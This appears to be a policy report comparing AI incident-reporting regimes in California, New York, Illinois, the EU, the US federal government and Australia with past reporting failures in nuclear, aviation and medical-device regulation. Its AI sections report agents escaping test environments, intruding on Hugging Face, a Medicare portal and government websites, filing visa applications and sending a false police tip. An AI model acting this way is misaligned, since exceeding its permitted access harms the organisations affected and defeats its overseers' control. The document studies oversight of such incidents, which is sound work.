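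The first summary may contain very little. The office has already said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, and no other incident made public in 2026 clearly meets it. The office also has a reason to leave out details that other developers would find useful, because so few companies train frontier models that even an anonymous account could reveal its source.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53 and can seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to report, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. By the end of September, he had opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity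 incidents involving the company. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day LAist published *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its testing, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found.

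CBS News lists no claim under SB 53. For such a claim, Bonta would have had to show that the break-in met a threshold that another state office had already said it did not meet. The older nuisance and unfair competition laws also offer him stronger remedies, since a judge can order a company to change how it operates, while under SB 53 he can seek only fines. Such an order could resemble one from the NRC, but a court would issue it, possibly years later and after a trial over whether OpenAI was at fault.

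### New York and Illinois

New York's reports will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports, and the department can write regulations. When the governor's office announced the final terms in December 2025, it said the attorney general would be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The power to write rules may matter more than the fines, because the department could explain what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means in the definition of an incident that New York copied from California.

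The independent audits that Illinois law requires could give officials an account to compare with a developer's own, since an auditor reading the company's records might find an incident the company never reported.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of any authority that receives frontier AI reports. They took effect on 2 August 2026 and have three steps.

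1. *Article 91* lets the Commission require a developer to supply documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
2. *Article 92* lets the office evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
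3. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request can face a fine. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

Under all three articles, the Commission "may" act, but a report doesn't oblige it to. Under Article 73, by contrast, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days. That deadline will cover hiring software and medical AI once the delayed high-risk rules apply, but it doesn't cover the general-purpose models that caused the incidents of 2026.

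The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and in a separate set of requests it asked makers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor a model after release.

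It is unclear how far incident reports caused that second set of requests. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to those incidents. It also reported that the office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But the questions covered general duties, which the office would probably have checked anyway because its powers were only three weeks old.

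The next round is easier to trace to the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the office had sent both companies specific questions about them on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she explained that the companies had been filing reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture. She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step.

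Those reports led an authority with legal powers to ask for more, but a regulator with a complete set of reports would not need to ask a company how many incidents it has had.

The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. It excludes testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The text partly supports the official, because the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines that phrase as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not include an escape.

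The dispute matters less for one of the two models in the break-in, since OpenAI had withheld only the other from the public. The remedies are a harder problem, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model keeps it from customers but does little about a model that only its developer uses.

### The US federal government

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and its recommendations are due in early February 2027.

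Within a week of its creation, and after Anthropic's disclosures about the visa applications and the false police tip, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* treats this as the start of compulsory accountability.

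Saying that the US requires AI companies to report incidents goes too far. The task force called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that reports of its statement did not identify any way of monitoring compliance or any penalty. On 17 October Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

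Clayton said that the force immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Anthropic had strong reasons to agree, but the instruction had no statutory backing.

At its first formal meeting, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official for research and engineering, to design a process for labs to notify federal officials of breaches, hacks and other incidents, Hoefer reports. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their voluntary practices. These call on a developer to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what its agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. The developer should also strengthen its controls before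 restarting the system. A nuclear plant's operating licence contains similar conditions for restarting, but under the federal practices the developer decides when it has met the practices' conditions.

Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and enforce existing law, including product liability law. "We're not just going to sit around" and wait for companies' own accounts, he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software company, so its article is weak evidence of a change in federal policy. If the report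 is right, the limit on liability would be a first step towards the safe harbour GovAI recommends, although it could not bind state attorneys general such as Bonta.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and sue. Its current industry-wide inquiry includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*, relaying Reuters, describes it as the first formal US enforcement investigation to focus on the dangers of AI agents acting on their own. Iowa's attorney general is leading a group of 15 states that have asked OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face break-in.

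### Australia

In June an OpenAI agent that was collecting public health data gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and to other government systems. OpenAI noticed this in August while reviewing its models' behaviour. On 10 September it e-mailed a government agency's general inbox, and the message took several days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the formal notice.

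Australian law did not require OpenAI to report. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The government commissioned a rapid review, which the prime minister's department ran with the signals intelligence agency, the Australian AI Safety Institute and others. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It has not released the findings, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested national security was the reason. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that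 the review creates no duty and sets no start date.

The planned regulator would be much stronger than the recommendation. It could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or fail to notify the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" crime for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

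The obligations Australia is considering would cover every stage of a model's development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, so they could reach a model still in testing without the argument now under way in Brussels. But the national standards are not due until the end of 2026, and the bill should reach parliament in 2027, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. In October OpenAI and Anthropic told Australian legislators that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that reporting was at their own discretion until there was one.

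### Which responses a report triggered

A response counts as a triggered action only if an authority first received a report, whether legally required or voluntary. A public announcement doesn't count as a report.

| Incident | How the authority learned | Response and power used | Triggered action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, California | Public statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit under nuisance and unfair competition law | Probably not, because the public statements were enough |
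| Hugging Face break-in, EU | OpenAI told the Commission before the public knew | Specific questions in November under the AI Act | Probably, though press reports contributed |
| Anthropic models enter three outside organisations, EU | Anthropic told the Commission before publishing | The same | Probably, with the same doubt |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, Australia | OpenAI's e-mail in September | Government review, without any special power over OpenAI | Yes |
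| Anthropic model files visa applications, US | Anthropic told the State Department | The Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic to help those affected; no statute | Yes, but with no legal force |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip, Philadelphia | Anthropic told the police in October | Police criticised the delay; the force demanded immediate disclosure from all developers days later; no statute | Possibly, together with the visa case |
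| OpenAI agents probe SEC and Census websites | OpenAI disclosed it after an internal review | California subpoena about a week later, under the attorney general's investigative powers | Unclear, because the investigation was already open |

The FTC's inquiry is harder to trace to a particular incident because it covers the whole industry. Axios reported in September 2026, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the public disclosure could not have prompted it.

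The two clearest cases, Australia and the visa applications, both began with a notice that no law required. The EU's November questions are the only probable example of a binding response to reports that companies may have had a legal duty to file. California's lawsuit is the most forceful response in the table, but it happened because a victim noticed the intrusion and made it public.

None of these responses has yet made a company change or withdraw a model. The most severe restraint so far was voluntary. OpenAI cited safety concerns when it postponed the release of a new model, days after the Australian breach became public.

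### Do the lessons reach other developers?

When one nuclear plant finds a dangerous fault, the NRC can send a notice to every plant that might share it. AI regulators have no duty to do the same. Kara's brief for GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to share lessons across the industry. It recommends that developers draw up plans to fix failures, that officials check the fixes, and that someone pass on the lessons.

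The main existing channel is private. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

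- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards);
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities of concern, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act on its own.

A recipient may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving its monitoring or its plans for responding to incidents.

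The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples. In the summer of 2026, agents from four members, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, got into outside organisations' systems. If members had been warning each other about escapes, fewer of them might have had the same failure. However, an escaped agent doesn't fit neatly into the three categories, and a company can't warn others about an escape it hasn't noticed. Public disclosure may have done more. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced their own incidents soon after OpenAI did, which suggests that some of them had gone back to check.

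The forum also opposes one of GovAI's main recommendations, mandatory reporting of near misses. It argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because broad legal definitions would bury important reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It adds that a body that receives reports may still lack the capacity to act on them, which fairly describes California's office. The forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty. The number of reports also depends on the definition. Even if Bonta's figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI is right, that is about half the number of licensee event reports that the NRC read from the whole US nuclear industry in 2024. A duty to report every attempt by an agent to get round a restriction would produce many more.

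Two newer proposals would bring in more participants. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for one of them, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Governments would only observe, and the exchange would have no authority to make a member act on a finding.

On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot of AI incident reporting at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. Countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then on how to exchange it securely. Wong cited aviation's practice of studying near misses. He also pointed out that governments and businesses using AI models see serious failures themselves, including some that no existing rule requires anyone to report,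 according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Reports from these users would be a useful check on developers, who supply most of what governments now know.

The US government already runs a similar clearinghouse for software flaws. Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage, collects flaws that AI models have discovered, checks them, removes duplicates and speeds fixes to software makers and operators of critical systems, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. If an agent escaped through a flaw in widely used sandbox software, Gold Eagle could help other developers fix the same flaw. But its role does not include explaining why the agent tried to escape or why nobody was watching.

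## Reports that were on file and changed nothing

A regulator that can choose how to respond to a report may do too little, or nothing. Nuclear, aviation and medical device regulators did so in five well-documented cases, although they held the relevant reports or data. Investigators later traced what officials had done with that information. The information did not always stall at the same step, so comparing the cases helps show which parts of a reporting system matter most.

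### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor system. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, but it failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped. Operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that the valve sits on. A rising level normally means that the system is full, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. It took them about 20 minutes to close a second valve and stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and the event had no serious consequences.

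Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox was running near full power. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators believed that it had closed. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the leak lasted more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. Derivan draws on his experience as the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977 to defend the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

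Several people had seen the danger in between:

- In November 1977 Joe Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, suggested warning the company's customers. A colleague from the department that handled operator training answered that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, according to Devanney, in *A Little Background*.
- In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake.
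- In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who led the manufacturer's work on emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo. He thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee.

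The NRC and the manufacturer had both investigated the 1977 event. But neither told the other plants what operators should do if the pressure fell while the water level rose, even though only nine reactors of this make were running in the country.

The NRC also commissioned an inquiry from an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, who in early 1980 criticised the agency for having no systematic way to learn from events at operating plants. One NRC inspector, James Creswell, had pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse for months and took them to two commissioners days before the accident.

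In 1979 the NRC created an office to analyse operating data and put Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley engineer, in charge of it. The precursor programme began in the same period, and the present rule on licensee event reports took effect in 1984. The power companies set up their own institute to circulate operating experience, so a warning from one plant had a second way to reach the others.

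### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

The next failure happened at Davis-Besse, the plant where the earlier warning had come from. After the NRC's Bulletin 2001-01 asked operators about cracked nozzles in reactor lids, most of the high-risk plants agreed to inspect by the end of 2001. By late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not done so, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. It told the NRC that stopping earlier could be expensive and cause power shortages in Ohio.

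In November 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant and sent it to the commissioners. The NRC never issued it. Instead, FirstEnergy agreed to shut the plant on 16 February and to take precautions in the meantime. One precaution was to postpone maintenance on the emergency cooling pumps so that they would be available if a nozzle broke, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS (2002).

The inspection finally took place during the February shutdown. In March, workers found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the lid's six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. Congress's auditors, GAO (2004), called it the most serious safety issue in the commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

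The NRC's inspector general concluded that senior officials had "strong justification" for ordering an early shutdown, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002). He also found that staff had allowed the delay largely because of what a shutdown would cost the owner, as the trade magazine ENR reported. NRC chairman Richard Meserve rejected this in his reply, NRC (2003), describing the order as a contingency that the agreed February shutdown date had made unnecessary.

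Meserve's account is plausible, because regulators often draft an order to gain leverage in a negotiation. But it doesn't explain why February was safe enough when the staff had asked for December. An NRC official correctly told Ideastream that the bulletin was not a regulatory requirement, which helps explain the outcome. The NRC couldn't enforce its inspection date without an order, and it had no written test for when to issue one. The staff had screened the issue and judged it serious, but the process failed at the step from that judgement to action.

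The NRC also lacked accurate information. GAO found that the agency should have identified the corrosion but that its oversight "did not generate accurate information on plant conditions", as quoted by CBS News. Some of the inaccuracy was deliberate. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay, and it paid $28 million under an agreement that avoided a trial.

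The NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids and rebuilt its system for handling operating experience, which led to the Clearinghouse that now sorts incoming reports. In NRC (2004), the agency objected that GAO's draft report was unbalanced and disagreed with GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. That recommendation was the most relevant of GAO's proposals, since a written test would have required the staff to explain why the plant could run past December.

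### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA received the flight recorder data on 4 November, made a preliminary risk assessment the next day and issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The directive gave pilots a procedure for handling the fault but left the software unchanged.

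The FAA then used its standard risk method to estimate what would happen if Boeing never fixed the software. The estimate, dated 3 December, was 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of a fleet that would grow to about 4,800 aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* confirms that the FAA predicted more than 15 crashes over 30 years, and notes that the figure already assumed pilots had the directive. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* says the estimate prompted the directive, but the directive came first.

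A review board at the FAA's Seattle office considered the estimate on 11 December. The fleet kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes had the same cause.

#### Why 15 crashes did not ground the fleet

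The estimated total covered decades of flying, and the FAA expected a software fix by July 2019. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the estimate works out at about 3.6 crashes per 100 million flight hours. The FAA's guideline for the risk to one person on one flight is about 10 per 100 million. At the estimated rate, the chance of another crash among the few hundred aircraft in service before the expected July fix was roughly one in 40. An official who trusted the estimate could have decided in good faith to wait.

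The estimate was unreliable because it assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The estimated risk rises in proportion to that failure rate, so it would exceed the guideline if more than about three crews in 100 failed, and would be more than three times the guideline if one in ten did.

The FAA already had evidence that crews might do much worse. Two Lion Air crews had met the fault on consecutive flights of the same aircraft. The first landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed. At a failure rate of one in 100, the chance of at least one failure in two flights is 2%. The comparison is not exact, because neither crew had the directive, and having it should have improved the odds. But the FAA concluded from the first flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could deal with it using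 existing procedures (FAA, 2022).

Boeing had more serious evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the same fault in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result with the FAA.

#### What the inquiries found

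The House committee accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with public safety. It never established who in the FAA's leadership had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told investigators that he wasn't familiar with its details. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off".

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a milder but in some ways more worrying conclusion. According to HSToday, the FAA had followed its own process, but that process left much to engineers' judgement and lacked data on how pilots react to unusual failures. The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and the FAA agreed. An earlier review, Department of Transportation OIG (2021), had found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until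 after the first crash.

The National Academies committee that reviewed the risk method could not examine the December 2018 estimate, because the FAA declined to discuss it. The committee found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that the inputs could be unreliable. For a different aircraft problem, he had asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly, received very different answers and settled on one in 100.

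The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 directive and required new flight control software. MCAS now compares two sensors and can push the nose down only once for each high reading. When it approved these changes, the FAA also stopped relying on pilots to react quickly as the safeguard against this kind of failure.

### Reagan National Airport, 2025

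On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was using Route 4, a published route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways.

In March the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) announced that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in 85 of those cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal (2025).

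*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists six systems for reporting safety events, including NASA's. Pilots and controllers filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between airliners and helicopters near the airport. They described complicated airspace, poor radio communication, controllers doing two jobs at once and helicopters flying too high, all of which contributed to the accident or matched its circumstances.

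Four more systems recorded aircraft movements or cockpit warnings automatically:

| What the data showed near the airport | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Within 1,000 feet of each other | 65.6 a month |
| Within 500 feet of each other | 5.6 a month |
| Cockpit alarms telling an airline crew to climb or descend | 15 a month |

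Price also found that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once. But nobody had the job of putting these figures together. The systems had different rules on who could see the data, and the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so even the NTSB's first counts conflicted. Some systems that could have tracked close encounters weren't used to do so. Helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft had set off airliners' alarms. The Army's safety database contained no near misses around the airport, and the Army didn't monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't notice how often they flew too high.

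Screening and judgement therefore both failed. The people closest to the danger, a working group on helicopter safety, had proposed changes to Route 4, but the group's work was largely informal and the FAA did not adopt the changes. Price adds that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The probable cause includes the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data, and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The FAA had already closed the stretch of Route 4 near the airport after an urgent NTSB recommendation in March 2025, but the NTSB cannot order it to adopt the other recommendations.

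### Surgical staplers, until 2019

A medical device manufacturer must report a malfunction to the FDA if a repeat could cause death or serious injury, even if nobody was hurt the first time. From the late 1990s, the FDA let makers of certain devices send some of these reports on familiar problems as periodic summaries, similar to the drug rule's periodic reports on known side effects. They still had to report deaths and unusual events individually.

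The summaries, however, did not go into the FDA's public database. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a health news service, revealed that companies had sent at least 1.1 million reports this way since 2016. Some concerned surgical staplers, which close tissue and blood vessels. The public database contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the summaries. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have concluded that failures were rare.

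The FDA had both sets of reports but clearly failed to share the lesson. It is less certain that FDA staff misjudged the danger, because a large number of malfunctions might be unremarkable for a device used in a great many operations. But the agency's behaviour once the figures were public suggests it had not looked hard enough. It counted more than 41,000 reports on staplers from 2011 to early 2018, including 366 deaths, and warned surgeons. In June 2019 it ended the programme and published the old summaries. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use out of the lowest risk class, so manufacturers must now submit evidence to the FDA before selling a new one.

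Some malfunction reports still arrive as summaries under a later programme, but these appear in the public database. This keeps most of the reduction in paperwork and lets outside readers check the reports again.

### The hindsight objection

Investigators read these files knowing the outcome, which an official reading them a year earlier did not know. After a crash, people look for the fault that caused it and skip the many other warnings that were not followed by an accident. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an event's outcome overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. A regulator that acted on every warning as alarming as the ones in these files might needlessly close reactors and ground aircraft several times a year.

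The objection is weaker when someone wrote down the specific danger beforehand and a cheap response was available. It is weakest for Three Mile Island. People in three organisations had independently identified the mistake the operators later made, and a letter to the owners of nine reactors would have cost almost nothing. Sending such letters would have been worthwhile even if 100 a year had proved unnecessary.

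Analysts tested the objection more directly, though only after the accident. They applied the precursor method to about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, whatever their outcome, and picked out 169 as precursors. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse ranked among the most serious. The Kemeny commission's finding that such an accident "should have been expected" after 400 reactor-years of operation is more vulnerable to the objection, because an average accident rate doesn't point to any one plant or mistake.

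The 737 MAX case supports only a narrower criticism. The FAA made its estimate before the second crash, but the estimate didn't clearly call for grounding the fleet. Officials can still be faulted for relying on a guess about pilots even though one of the two crews that had encountered the fault had just crashed. Grounding the fleet would have been expensive, but testing that guess with ordinary airline crews in a simulator would not have been.

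The NRC staff's draft order shows that they were already concerned about Davis-Besse in 2001. But they feared that a cracked nozzle would break off, and nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity in the reactor's lid. The corrosion had been developing for years, so the extra six or seven weeks of operation were a small part of the exposure. The case supports criticism of how the NRC made its decision more than it supports the claim that the agency ignored a warning of corrosion.

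The well-known figure of 15,214 close encounters at Reagan airport is the weakest evidence in that case. It works out to the 390 a month in Price's table, so it appears to include aircraft up to a mile apart, which is routine where a helicopter route runs beneath an approach path. To know whether the airport was unusually dangerous, an analyst would also need figures from similar airports. The 500-foot encounters and the rejected proposals to change Route 4 are much stronger evidence. The FAA was able to close the route within weeks once it decided to.

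The objection mostly doesn't apply to the stapler case because it involves no single disaster. Critics need only argue that surgeons should have been able to see the reports the FDA already had, not that the FDA should have predicted anything.

| Case | Report received | Screened | Seriousness judged | Action | Lesson shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes, the NRC investigated the 1977 event | By individuals, not by the agency | None | **No**, other plants heard nothing |
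| Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 | Partly, since the company's answers misled the NRC | Yes | Yes, staff drafted a shutdown order | **Too late**, after a negotiated delay | Yes, through the bulletin |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Partly, since Boeing's simulator result was missing | Yes | **Badly**, on a guess about pilots | A directive, but no grounding | Partly, pilots received a procedure |
| Reagan airport, 2025 | Yes from airlines and controllers, no from the Army | **No**, nobody combined the data | **No**, except by local staff | None | No, helicopter operators didn't know about the alarms |
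| Surgical staplers, until 2019 | Yes, in summary form | Unclear | Unclear | Little until 2019 | **No**, surgeons couldn't see the summaries |

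## Whether the lessons carry over to frontier AI

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medicine have ignored some good reports and acted on others within days. People who want frontier AI developers to report incidents in the same way are counting on the successes. Their argument has three premises:

1. Reports led the regulators to act, and accidents, press coverage or lawsuits alone would not have done so.
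2. The design of the reporting regimes, such as their broad criteria and fixed responses, explains why the reports had that effect.
3. Frontier AI resembles the older industries in the ways that matter.

If any of these is false, copying the rules might produce paperwork and little else.

### Did the reports cause the actions?

The evidence is strongest for the two vaccine cases, in which reports to VAERS alerted officials, and weakest for the Boeing 787, whose battery failures were public. The cracked nozzles at the Oconee nuclear plant fall in between because outsiders could not have seen them, but the power companies' own institute might have spread the news without a report to the NRC.

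A critic can accept all this and still object to how researchers choose their cases. Wei and Heim picked their nine industries because they had "robust" reporting regimes. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's proposal for the UK, takes aviation and medicine as its models. Suppose that 20 industries adopted reporting rules and regulators acted on the reports in only five. A study of those five would find written criteria and deadlines in every one, but the other 15 might have had them too.

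A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality aren't enough to make a reporting scheme succeed. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential scheme modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA again received the reports. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A pilot can report to ASRS without the airline's consent, but a railway worker can use the rail scheme only if the employer has joined.

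Comparing places that have a rule with places that don't gives a better answer. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints about identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%.

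The study is the best reply to the selection objection because it does not depend on a famous success. But it supports a slightly different claim, since the duty to report a breach probably made companies more careful whether or not officials acted on each report. States that tightened their laws may also have been taking other steps against identity theft.

### Did the design or the licence do the work?

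The strongest responses in the older regimes relied on a licence or approval that the regulator could take away. A sceptic can argue that this power made the regimes effective, and that reports only helped regulators decide where to use it. If so, a reporting duty will achieve much less in frontier AI, where developers need no licence.

Entergy's conduct after the Arkansas accident suggests that the sceptic is largely right about why companies comply. But power alone does not make a regulator act, as the delay at Davis-Besse showed, and the regulator also needs to know where to look.

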